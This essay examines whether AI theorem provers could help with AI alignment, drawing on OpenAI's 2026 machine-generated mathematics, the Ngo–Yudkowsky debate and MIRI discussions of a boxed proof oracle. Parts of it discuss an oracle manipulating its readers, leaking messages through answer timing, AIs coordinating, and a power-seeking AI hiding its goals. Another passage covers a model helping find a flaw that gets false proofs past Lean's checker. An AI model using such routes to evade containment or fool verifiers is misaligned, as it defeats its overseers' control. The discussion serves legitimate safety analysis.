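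On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results together with Lean proofs. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the AI generated the mathematical arguments, while staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs. On 8 September, OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. The problem asks whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down when the flow starts out smooth, and OpenAI claims to have proved that they can. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the AI took about 88 hours to find the proof, and formalisation and verification took another 17. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, called the problem "apparently" solved but said that the proof still needed examination, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI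 publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI posed the model roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. So people chose the problems, and according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, they published the manuscripts the company judged significant enough.

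*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure that roughly 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, or about 156 of the 372 if each family has one main result. The share is a little higher among the famous problems. In October, Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, went through 38 families chosen for their prominence and listed a Lean proof of the headline result for 19 of them, two of which had been only partly inspected. In five more, Lean covered only a companion result. Xie didn't run any of the Lean code. The table gives some of the claims and the Lean status that Xie recorded.

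| Problem | Claimed result | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture, on how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems | True | Yes |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 steps at most | Yes |
| Irrationality exponent of π, on how closely fractions can approximate it | Equals 2, as for almost every number | Yes |
| Mahler conjecture, on the volumes of convex shapes | True | Symmetric case only |
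| Riemann zeta function | No zeros with real part above 7/8 | Partly inspected |
| Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions | No algorithm can decide whether every polynomial equation has a solution in fractions | No |
| Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects | True | No |

OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could have problems and promised quick corrections. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three a day after release and revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company says it found the problems in an internal audit and that, according to a spokesperson, about half of the results were released without full verification.

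Human reviewers are unlikely to check the remaining manuscripts quickly. Xie notes that some are 170 or 200 pages long, that none had been peer reviewed, and that OpenAI's catalogue of formalisations marks their review status as "unchecked". A kernel catches errors like a wrong sign, so the withdrawals are a fairly good argument for formal proof. They also make it unwise to treat all 722 manuscripts as evidence of what AI can prove.

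### What independent checks have found

Aryal ran 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects through Lean again to study how the proofs are built. He found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than they would have been without them, compared with 13% in mathlib, Lean's main library, which people have mostly written by hand. One would expect this from a reward that is given when Lean accepts a proof and isn't reduced for clutter.

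Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the formal proofs with the written ones in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. In an easy opening example, they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and they asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², which left the user with a machine-checked theorem and a written proof that was still wrong.

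Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean result uses five, so it is weaker, and its proof is different. In another case, both the bound and the argument for it differ. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replies that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

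The Lean version of a result can differ from the manuscript in its statement as well as its proof. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's collection in which the manuscript requires a two-dimensional object but the Lean version does not. OpenAI's documentation acknowledges the omission.

Written proofs have fared worse where reviewers looked closely. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI tool for refereeing proofs, found a non-trivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, though the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a proof after OSVerify had found a major error, and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found a second error, which broke the proof. This supports checking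 proofs with a kernel, because adding more AI reviewers doesn't help much if they all miss the same mistake.

The releases continued anyway, and on 26 October OpenAI announced a proof, in every dimension, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a turning needle needs. It also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be, and said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. OpenAI is keeping the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it, so others cannot yet check the claim.

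### What Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about

On 5 September 2021, long before any of these results, Yudkowsky discussed the safety of such a prover with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AI seemed very hard. He was more hopeful because he expected AIs to do most of that work at some point, and he thought an AI might become very intelligent without becoming very agentic, meaning inclined to pursue goals in the world. He used mathematics as a test case, asking whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in the field without killing everyone.

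Yudkowsky said that his view ruled out very little. If an AI that only proved theorems could make some pivotal act possible, without having to explain the theorems to people, he said that would "immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research to pursue". But he didn't know of such an act, and in a later question-and-answer thread he again raised the question of which theorem could save anyone. He also said that he wouldn't know how to build the prover without killing everybody.

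Ngo then described how one might build it, with one AI proposing mathematical statements and another trying to prove them, each pushing the other to improve. He expected that the prover could become far better than people without forming goals about anything outside mathematics. He saw GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, as modest evidence for this, because it could do some reasoning without being very agentic.

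Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was underestimating what it takes to prove theorems. He argued that people prove them with mental machinery they also use to make tools and deal with one another, so he expected great skill at proof to carry over to making things and manipulating people. He compared this to a system that learns to drive red cars and, with a few alterations, will also drive blue ones, whether or not anyone wanted that.

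But Yudkowsky made an exception for shallow systems, using the ABC conjecture as an example. The conjecture says that when whole numbers *a* and *b* share no common factor and add up to *c*, *c* is only rarely much larger than the product of the distinct primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. If aliens offered an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the conjecture, he said, people would have a plausible though uncertain way to save the world. They could build a shallow mind that had learned an enormous number of proof patterns through self-play and made up for its lack of depth with memory and search.

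Yudkowsky denied that this had any significant overlap with getting an AI to help solve alignment. Ngo had in mind an AI that understood mathematics more deeply than people do, not a shallow one. Yudkowsky thought that an AI trained only on domains like mathematics would probably not destroy the world while its general intelligence was at the bottom of the human range, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo answered that evolution had done very little to make human brains good at science, so an AI might reach Einstein's level at science well before it was that good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky accepted a version of this but thought Ngo would overestimate how good an AI could get at science without also getting good at taking over the world.

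Yudkowsky's appeal to human mathematicians seems weaker than the rest of his case. Evolution never selected people for proving theorems, so they had to use abilities they already had, whereas an AI can be trained directly on proofs. The human example shows that general abilities can produce mathematics, but it leaves open whether a more specialised system could too.

The new proofs don't refute either of them. Later that month, Yudkowsky wrote that he was fine with something proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, and that designing nanomachinery was a different order of problem. We can test, at least roughly, whether the systems that got this far were narrow.

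### Specialised provers and general models

AlphaProof and BFS-Prover fit Ngo's picture fairly well. They trained heavily on formal proofs, and neither showed any sign of pursuing another goal. General models have since done more new mathematics, though. The records published with OpenAI's August results name the model as Astra and the framework as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). The work took a week. OpenAI describes the model behind the 722 manuscripts only as a frontier model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the company says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

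Translating known mathematics into Lean is a somewhat different job, and a dedicated product leads at it. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorems from one of the top mathematics journals. As of 2 October, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover had proved 40 of them in Lean. Systems built around two general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, had proved 34 and 33. No other entrant had proved a theorem that Axiom Prover had not. The lead is modest, and Axiom Prover may itself use a general model.

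General models can prove hard theorems, but this doesn't show that a general model is required. AI companies put most of their money into models that can do many kinds of work, since that is what they sell. A system trained only on mathematics with the same budget might do as well or better, but there is much less evidence about how far that approach could go.

### Does skill at proof bring wider abilities?

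Two results seem to support Yudkowsky's argument. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used for the 34 Annals theorems, also helped Patrick Hulin find a soundness bug in Lean's kernel. The same model can therefore help to prove theorems and help to find ways to get false proofs past the program that checks them, which closely fits the example of red and blue cars. General models were also good at finding faults in the Annals statements. Audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalisations after people had written and reviewed them all.

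GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model, and companies want their models to be good at code, which is why products like Codex exist. Its skill at finding bugs may therefore not come from its practice at proofs at all. To test this, someone would have to train a prover on formal mathematics alone until it matched the best current systems, then see what else it could do. AlphaProof only roughly approximates that experiment, because it started from a pretrained language model and worked at the level of school competitions.

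Developers also hope that work on proofs will improve general ability. In an interview with Scientific American, two members of OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad team discussed how work on complex proofs could help lead to artificial general intelligence. If they are right, a company that tries to build a better prover may also get a more capable general system. That would count against Ngo's hope of keeping proving ability separate from general ability, although it wouldn't show that the system had acquired goals of its own.

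There is a little evidence that the recent results came from something like Yudkowsky's shallow mind, with huge memory and search in place of depth. Xie most often found an established method applied in a new setting, and none of the 38 families contained a new theory on the scale of the last century's great ones. Aryal found that OpenAI's formal proofs miss many chances to prove a repeated piece once and reuse it. They achieve 31% of the shortening available from such reuse, compared with 73% in mathlib. But Xie also credits some of the proofs with new devices, and all of Xie's judgements here are provisional and rely on AI readings. Aryal's measurements may also reflect how a model writes Lean more than how it finds ideas. Most human mathematics also applies known methods in new settings, so "shallow" may not be a useful description of a system that can settle open conjectures this way.

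Agency is easier to see than depth. An AI that works on one problem for 88 hours has to make plans, drop the ones that fail and keep track of what it has learned. This shows more agency than Ngo had seen in GPT-3, though only within mathematics. It doesn't imply that the system has a goal beyond the proof, and the finished proof wouldn't reveal one, because an AI that wanted power and was waiting for a better opportunity could submit the same proof as an AI with no further goal.

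So the good behaviour of today's provers is only weak evidence that much stronger ones will behave well. Nor do their broad abilities give much reason to think that proof skill itself is dangerous. Still, the strongest source of new proofs today is a general agent, often run with tools and for days at a time. A kernel can check the agent's finished proof, but it does not limit what the agent does while searching for one.

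## The theorem to be proved, and why pessimists say nobody can state it

Even if the prover is safe and the checker has no bugs, somebody still has to give the prover a statement to prove. Mathematics has plenty of open conjectures for OpenAI's models to work on, but pessimists from agent foundations say that alignment has almost nothing comparable. They make this argument most directly in an unfinished dialogue by Yudkowsky and in a discussion thread from 2022.

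### Alice, Bob and the sealed box

In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky imagines a conversation between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who works at MIRI. He published it on Arbital, a website explaining mathematics and AI alignment, and left the second half as notes.

Alice thinks that such an AI, an oracle, would be much safer than a genie, an AI that acts in the world itself. Bob points out that a genie with its own nanotechnology could protect people from other superintelligent AIs, at least for a while. An oracle could do this only if someone asked it how to build something like a genie, and using the answer would be no safer than building the genie directly. If the oracle is only 0.01% safer, Bob says, it isn't worth the lower chance of saving the world.

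To illustrate his comparison with invented numbers, suppose an oracle has a 90% chance of working as intended, but a working oracle has only a 0.1% chance of preventing catastrophe. Its overall chance of preventing catastrophe is then 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.09%. A genie with a 5% chance of working, and a 50% chance of preventing catastrophe if it works, has an overall chance of 2.5%. But this comparison counts only successes. A failed genie could kill everyone, while a failed oracle in a good box might not. Bob can ignore that difference only if he expects other AIs to kill everyone anyway, so people who are less pessimistic have more reason to prefer the oracle.

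Alice then makes the box more secure. She seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon with only a radio link for its answers, runs the AI inside three layers of simulation, and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob replies that people can't foresee every strategy of something much smarter than they are. The AI might manipulate whoever reads its answers, and it could learn a lot by studying its own code. So Alice limits the answers to a few bits and fixes when they are delivered, because a delay could also carry a message.

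Bob asks what anyone could do with a few bits. Alice suggests asking which of two policies is better for getting humanity out of danger from AI. The answer takes only one bit, but nobody can check it. An AI with the wrong goals could pick the policy that helps a hostile AI later, and Bob thinks the two AIs could coordinate.

Alice's last version avoids this. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), which are enough for most ordinary mathematics. The proof goes to a verifier, which prints 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the verifier. The AI doesn't choose the question, and a 0 means only that the verifier received no valid proof. Bob agrees that the complete system "might actually work".

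But Bob also calls the box useless. When Alice proposes asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable in ZF, he asks how the answer would save the world. She says that the box could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob replies that MIRI's researchers hardly ever know exactly which theorem they want before they know whether it is true, and that when they do, it is for "maybe 7 days at a time". He guesses that if they had always had the box, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead and their own would be a week or a month ahead, because "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them". The natural way to test that estimate is to look at MIRI's own theorems.

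Some mathematicians have a similar doubt about AI in their own field. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Daniel Litt asks whether AI is accelerating research if it helps people find a lemma in a paper but doesn't help them have good ideas. If OpenAI's 2026 results hold up, they are evidence that AI can come up with good ideas within a proof. They are much weaker evidence against Bob's view, because people posed the problems.

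Alice finally suggests letting the AI propose theorems. For example, it might show people the form of a tiling agent, an agent that can build successors with the same goals. Bob worries that a framework for AI could contain a decision-theory trick that lets the AI take over. He says MIRI has already found several possible tricks, including blackmail and Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates a decision. An AI that chooses which theorems people see has a rich output channel again, which it can use to influence how people design later AIs. Even if all the proofs were valid, people would have to judge for themselves whether the designs were safe.

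An unsigned comment on *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* suggests that the one-bit box is more useful than Bob implies. It says the box is equivalent to a good SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula becomes true for some choice of true and false for its variables. People can translate "this statement has a proof of at most a million symbols" into such a formula, but also "this number has a factor below *m*". A later comment adds that they can recover a whole solution one bit at a time, starting by asking whether there is one that begins with 1 or with 0, much as Christiano proposed to question his genies. About 1,000 yes-or-no questions would be enough to find a 300-digit factor. With a strong enough prover, the box's owner could therefore break encryption that relies on factoring, though that wouldn't obviously help save the world.

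### Asking for an optimiser

In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a question-and-answer thread from March 2022, an anonymous questioner looks for a theorem that would help with inner alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the objective it was trained on and not another goal it picked up during training. To the questioner, this looks like a mathematical problem that needn't mention people or the universe, although nobody seems to know how to state it precisely. Yudkowsky answers that people would be much closer to survival if they could state a theorem whose proof would save the world, but that nothing works this way.

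The questioner tries anyway, with a statement of the form

∃ *f* : (*A* → ℝ) → *A* such that *P*(*f*).

Here *A* is the set of possible actions, and a function of type *A* → ℝ gives each action a numerical score. The optimiser *f* takes such a function and returns one action. *P* is the property that people want *f* to have. As a rough version of *P*, the questioner suggests that *f* should not, while running, create other optimisers that cause *f* to fail at its objective. A proof would supply a particular *f* as the witness, which people could then use.

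Writing *P* down requires defining an optimiser. A definition that covers every program that searches for a good answer would include an ordinary route planner, while one limited to programs that openly compare scores would miss a harmful subprogram that did the same thing less obviously. The questioner later admits not really understanding what optimisation is.

A single bit from Alice's box could confirm that such an *f* exists, but people would still need the program itself.

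Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replies with a slightly different type, (*A* → *O*) → *A*, where *O* is the set of outcomes. A machine *f* of this type takes a description of how actions lead to outcomes and returns an action. For a thermostat in a room at 15°C, the description might pair "heat" with a later temperature of 20°C, "off" with 15°C and "cool" with 10°C. If 20°C is the best outcome, *f* should return "heat".

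Soares asks what an alignment property for *f* would have to say. It might say that *f*, given the actual description of the world, selects the best possible action. Such an *f* exists, and mathematicians call it argmax. If *u*(*a*) is the score of the outcome that follows from action *a*, then

argmax(*u*) = an action *a* with *u*(*a*) ≥ *u*(*b*) for every action *b*.

For a finite set of actions the proof is easy, because one can score every action and keep the best. A prover that returned argmax would have done what people asked, like the prover that returned the empty-list program. But suppose an action is a 100-bit plan, about as long as a twelve-letter word. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ plans. At a billion billion plans per second, argmax would need about 40,000 years. Scoring each plan would also require knowing what it would do to the world.

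Soares then considers a bounded version, in which *f* must find an action with a utility of at least 0.5 using a limited amount of computation. This limit rules out argmax, but it also makes the theorem false if the theorem covers every possible description. Suppose that one of the 10³⁰ plans has utility 1, all the others have utility 0, and *f* can only try plans one at a time. After 10¹⁵ tries, *f* will have seen about one plan in 10¹⁵ and will almost certainly have missed the good one. People would have to restrict the theorem to a class of descriptions that *f* can handle, and they would want that class to include one that fits the real world.

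Soares has two other objections to the bounded version. Understanding intelligence well enough to build an *f* with such a proof is probably harder than whatever other people are about to do with AGI, so the theorem would come too late. It would also leave a lot of utility unclaimed. But he sets both aside, because even if they didn't apply, the theorem would say only that *f* picks a good action when someone gives it a correct description of which actions have which utilities. An enormous part of the work is producing that description. It requires:

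- the true laws of physics, which nobody has in full
- a coarser description that an optimiser can work with, since it can't plan in terms of individual particles
- a way to calculate what follows from an action
- a way to evaluate how good the outcome is

Suppose the description in the thermostat example is wrong because an electrician has swapped two wires, so that "heat" turns on the cooling. The optimiser still returns "heat", because that action has the highest score in its description. The room gets colder, even though the theorem about *f* is still true. A mistake in the scores would do similar damage, because *f* would then select actions that lead to an outcome nobody wanted.

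Soares concludes that anyone who could do everything on this list would have solved alignment and a good part of the problem of making AI capable. They would still need a program to search the description for a high-ranking action, but he counts that as a capabilities problem.

### Two strawberries

Another reply in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* uses one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples. The commenter asks how anyone would state a theorem that an AGI will put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate without destroying the world. The AGI would have to invent and build all the technology it needed. The commenter says that anyone who can state this theorem has "done 250% of the work required to align an AGI".

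The usual version of the challenge asks an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell and then do nothing else. Nobody can make such a copy today, so the AI has to be very capable. If it makes the copy and doesn't pursue some other project, its designers have shown that they can direct it. If it then stops, they have also shown that they can limit it.

Some parts of the theorem look merely tedious to state, such as defining a plate and a strawberry, and specifying how closely two living things must match to count as identical. "Without destroying the world" is much harder. The theorem can't rule out every side effect, because the atoms for the strawberries have to come from somewhere and the computers will give off heat. If it rules out only large effects, it needs a measure of size. Counting the atoms the AI moves wouldn't work, because shifting a sand dune moves far more matter than releasing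 a lethal virus. A list of forbidden outcomes would omit any that its writers didn't think of.

The questioner replies that the theorem was never meant to achieve this much. It would ensure that people get their two strawberries, "almost certainly while destroying the world". The questioner thinks even that would be new, because nobody today could build an AI that maximised paperclips if they tried. They would get an AI that was trained to maximise paperclips but had other goals, just as evolution selected people for genetic fitness but few people have it as a goal.

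A proof that an AI pursues the goal it was given would remove one source of failure. Using the proof on its own would be dangerous, because an AI that reliably pursues a badly written goal may do more harm than an unreliable one. The proof would be useful mainly if others were making progress on how to write the goal.

### The argument in premises

The pessimists' reply, put as an argument, runs:

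1. A theorem worth having must say formally that some AI or plan is aligned.
2. Stating alignment formally is most of the work of solving it.
3. So by the time people can give the prover such a theorem, they hardly need the prover.

Soares is more cautious. He limits his claim to "the sorts of sentences people usually seem to hope for" and says he has not ruled out that a useful logical sentence exists.

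A useful theorem doesn't have to mention alignment. In Yudkowsky's story about aliens who would trade an aligned superintelligence for a proof of the ABC conjecture, the valuable theorem is about whole numbers. Soares allows that some simple mathematical question may be central to a pivotal act, but he doubts that anyone will find it. If people were going to succeed, he would expect to hear them explaining now why a particular conjecture was the only obstacle, with about a year of formalisation left. He hears no such explanations, but he also says that hardly anyone seems to be trying, which makes their absence weaker evidence for his doubt. Six weeks later, azsantosk collected Yudkowsky's remarks on the subject in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* (2022), so the idea attracted at least some interest.

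A lot depends on what "worth having" means. Bob wants a theorem that would save the world, while the questioner would settle for one that "would substantially help". Bob complains that people defend their favourite projects by saying that each contributes something to a larger effort. His complaint is fair if the claim is that the box solves alignment, but not if the claim is only that it helps. The narrower safety theorems that proponents of guaranteed safe AI want might well help, even if they wouldn't save the world by themselves.

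Pessimists don't insist on a theorem about all of human values. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he isn't asking for "provable" alignment or for an AI with exact human values. He would be glad to have a powerful AI that carried out a pivotal engineering task without being too likely to kill people on a vast scale. A theorem about this weaker goal would be easier to state, but perhaps not by much. The strawberry theorem already leaves out most of human values, and it still has to refer to people and the physical world.

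Stating alignment may be most of the work, but stating a problem isn't always the hard part. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when the whole number *n* is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. But the theorem was easier to state because people already knew exactly what adding and multiplying whole numbers meant.

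Alignment may be more like a question that David Hilbert posed in 1928, whether a mechanical procedure could decide which logical statements are provable. Proving that no such procedure exists required a definition of "mechanical procedure". Alan Turing gave both the definition and the proof in a 1936 paper. Agent foundations also lacks agreed definitions of its basic terms, such as "optimiser" and "goal", so this comparison favours the pessimists.

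If the field had well-posed theorems to prove, it could already have given them to human mathematicians. Participants in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* discuss paying Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, to work on alignment, and one reports advice that people at his level won't work on problems that don't interest them. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, someone asks agent-foundations researchers for the state of their field, and one person who replies doubts that it is feasible to point people at its parts. This is modest evidence that Bob's complaint is sincere and not just a reason to dismiss AI provers.

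Soares's bounded optimiser is a partial counterexample to his own side's claim that the theorem is harder to state than to prove. For a simple class of world descriptions, the theorem would be fairly easy to state and might be very hard to prove. His real objection is that someone else still has to supply the description of the world. The pessimists can make a stronger argument that doesn't require stating to be harder than proving in general. If the theorem includes the description and a measure of goodness, most of the work goes into writing it, and if it omits them, people can write it sooner but most of the work remains after the proof is finished.

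The conclusion that the prover arrives too late is less secure. Soares says that once people can define "aligned" in mathematics, they can describe how to build an aligned system directly. But a definition often comes without a usable method. A winning position in chess is one from which a player can force checkmate whatever the opponent does, yet for most positions early in a game, no computer can work out whether that definition applies. A formal measure of good outcomes might also be easy to write down but infeasible to calculate. And if defining alignment took twenty years and building a system that met the definition took another twenty, a prover that cut the second period to a month would be very valuable.

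Soares has a partial answer, which is that anyone who had everything on his list would already have most of the parts of a working AI. This argument is convincing for a ready-to-use description of the world, but much less convincing for an abstract definition of what such a description should achieve.

If the commenter's figure of 250% is even roughly right, stating the strawberry theorem is harder than aligning an AGI. Someone who insists on a proof of the theorem would then have chosen a harder problem than alignment, and people might align an AGI without ever stating the theorem. Developers already train models to be more honest without a formal definition of honesty, though pessimists don't trust such training to work on much more capable AI.

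### Twenty uses for a proof oracle

*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* tries to find theorems that would help with alignment. Its author doesn't think formal proof is a good roadmap for alignment, but rejects the stronger claim that provers wouldn't help at all. The imagined oracle takes a question written about as precisely as a Mathematical Olympiad problem, formalises it, proves it and summarises the proof for people. It can also find an object with a given property. One commenter objects that a theorem prover is normally given a statement that somebody has already formalised. The oracle would therefore do much of what pessimists say is the hard part.

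The table sorts ten of the twenty suggestions by whether people could write the formal statement themselves today.

| Suggestion | Can people state it now? | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Prove the Collatz conjecture | Yes | Nothing |
| Find encryption that quantum computers can't break | Yes, with standard definitions of security | Assurance that the key and message don't leak some other way |
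| Find the best trading program for past prices | Yes | A reason to expect it to work on future prices |
| Design the best chip for a given AI task | Yes, in a formal design language | A match between the design and the manufactured chip |
| Make an image generator that never reproduces its training images | Yes, with a chosen measure of similarity | A measure that matches what people regard as a copy |
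| Prove the natural abstraction hypothesis, that different minds tend to form the same concepts | Some versions | A version that matters for alignment |
| Write programs whose effects are limited in space and time | Not for effects on the physical world | A model of physics and a definition of an effect |
| Build an AI that makes as much diamond as possible | No | A definition of diamond that works in whatever terms the AI uses to describe the world |
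| Build a chatbot that is helpful, harmless and honest | No | Definitions of all three |
| Build an AI that people would endorse after unlimited study | No | Formal models of those people and of the world they study |

The suggestions closest to alignment are mostly the ones that people can't yet state, as the pessimists would predict. But this is one person's list, written to refute the claim that provers are useless, rather than a systematic search by specialists. The author thinks that only two or three of the twenty are practical with systems that people will build before the singularity, the point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow. The author guesses that most would be practical with a superintelligent prover in a box.

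Some theorems are easy to state because they leave out what makes the task useful. For example, a program can get the best possible return on past prices by storing them all and buying before every rise. The prover could show that no other program does better on those prices, but the program would not help its owner make money on future trades.

Encryption has a similar problem. The author wants messages that no future AI can read, and a commenter claims to already have an unbreakable method. This is presumably the one-time pad, which combines a message with a secret random key of the same length and uses each key only once. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that an eavesdropper who sees only the encrypted text learns nothing about the message beyond its length. But the author worries about an AI that can reconstruct people's minds, and the commenter points out that such an AI could get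 the message from the recipient's memory.

The Collatz conjecture is on the list because Paul Erdős remarked that mathematics may not be ready for such problems. The author infers that a proof would bring new methods and that some of these might help with alignment. This is Alice's argument, except that people would need to read the proof. Another suggestion is to acquire six million dollars and donate it to alignment work, presumably by solving the six Millennium Prize problems then open, each worth a million dollars. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is found to be correct, AI will have solved one of them.

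The author also suggests questions that aren't purely mathematical, such as whether the universe is deterministic, whether God exists and whether the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. An oracle can derive only what follows from the axioms and data people give it, so it can't settle such questions without the right measurements, however good it is at proof.

The diamond problem was meant to be easier than alignment because diamond is simpler to define than human welfare. A commenter replies that many people have worked for years on specifying the problem formally, and that an AI able to do so would be more than a theorem prover.

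The author defines an AI as aligned if, after people turn it on, a simulation of all living humans would agree that it is aligned, given infinite time and resources to study the world it created. The author calls definitions like this easy to specify but computationally intractable. This one is easy to write in English, but a formal version would need a mathematical description of every living person's mind and of the world those people would study.

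A commenter doubts that the definition is right even in English, because of "siren worlds", which look wonderful to anyone who inspects them but are terrible. Infinite time may not help, since human memory is finite, and people enhanced enough to understand everything might no longer share human values. The author answers that siren worlds are uncommon and arise only under intense optimisation pressure. That isn't very reassuring, because a godlike oracle could search extremely hard for anything that passed the inspection.

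In the comments, the author and one commenter also disagree about which suggestion is the most promising. The commenter thinks that only the helpful, harmless and honest chatbot looks approachable as a research plan, and that people would probably have to accept less nice definitions than they'd like. The author is surprised and would have guessed that the Collatz conjecture was the easiest to formalise. It clearly is, since people have already stated it in Lean, but the commenter was also asking which statement would be worth working on. Nobody has yet written a formal statement for the chatbot.

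## How much a prover would have helped alignment theory so far

Bob estimated that a perfect prover would have put the field "maybe a week or a month ahead". Three of MIRI's results, from 2013 to 2016, are documented well enough to test this estimate, because the records show roughly whether the time went into finding the definitions, the statement or the proof.

### The Löbian obstacle

An AI that rewrites its own code has to keep its goals intact every time. If each rewrite carries an independent 0.1% risk of corrupting them, the chance that they survive 10,000 rewrites is about 1 in 22,000. Testing can't easily push the risk per rewrite low enough. If a proof's axioms are true, it adds no new risk at each rewrite. Yudkowsky gave this as his reason for studying something like proof when he announced a draft paper with Marcello Herreshoff in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*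 (2013). They wanted to design a tiling agent, but the simplest design ran into a problem.

Suppose a parent agent reasons in a formal theory T and acts only when it finds a T-proof that the action is safe. It considers building a child that follows the same rule. The parent can't predict what the child will do, but it knows that the child will have a T-proof that its action is safe. To conclude that the action really is safe, the parent needs T to prove

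□φ → φ

for every statement φ of the form "this action is safe", where □φ means "T proves φ". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T includes ordinary arithmetic and proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ. So T would have to prove that every possible action is safe, including the harmful ones. An agent that trusted all of T's proofs would be in even worse trouble, because φ could then be "0 = 1".

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result about proofs of consistency:

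1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to T as an axiom.
2. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ.
3. That is the same as proving that the enlarged theory is consistent, since adding "φ is false" causes a contradiction only if T proves φ.
4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged theory can prove this only if it is inconsistent, so T proves φ.

A parent can still trust a child that uses a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₅ can approve a child using T₄, but after five generations the descendant uses T₀ and can't approve a child this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this loss of strength, though they thought these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle.

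A prover would have saved very little time on the obstacle. Löb's theorem was more than fifty years old, and the derivation takes a few lines once somebody has described the agent. A prover might have helped more with the workarounds, which the two researchers refined at workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. But the paper then turns to agents that reason with probabilities and agents with limited computing power, and it doesn't even partly solve the problems it raises there. Yudkowsky couldn't say what rule an agent with limited computing power should use to approve a change. Such an agent can't find the best option, and accepting any option that is good enough is too weak a rule.

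The probabilistic case stayed open for a long time. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason probabilistically, but he didn't show that such agents tile. *Tiling Agents*, an online index of posts on the subject, includes a 2018 post called "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard" and two 2024 posts in which Abram Demski sought first funding, after leaving MIRI, and then collaborators. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They describe these results as basic, which suggests that the field was short of people and the right assumptions more than of proving power.

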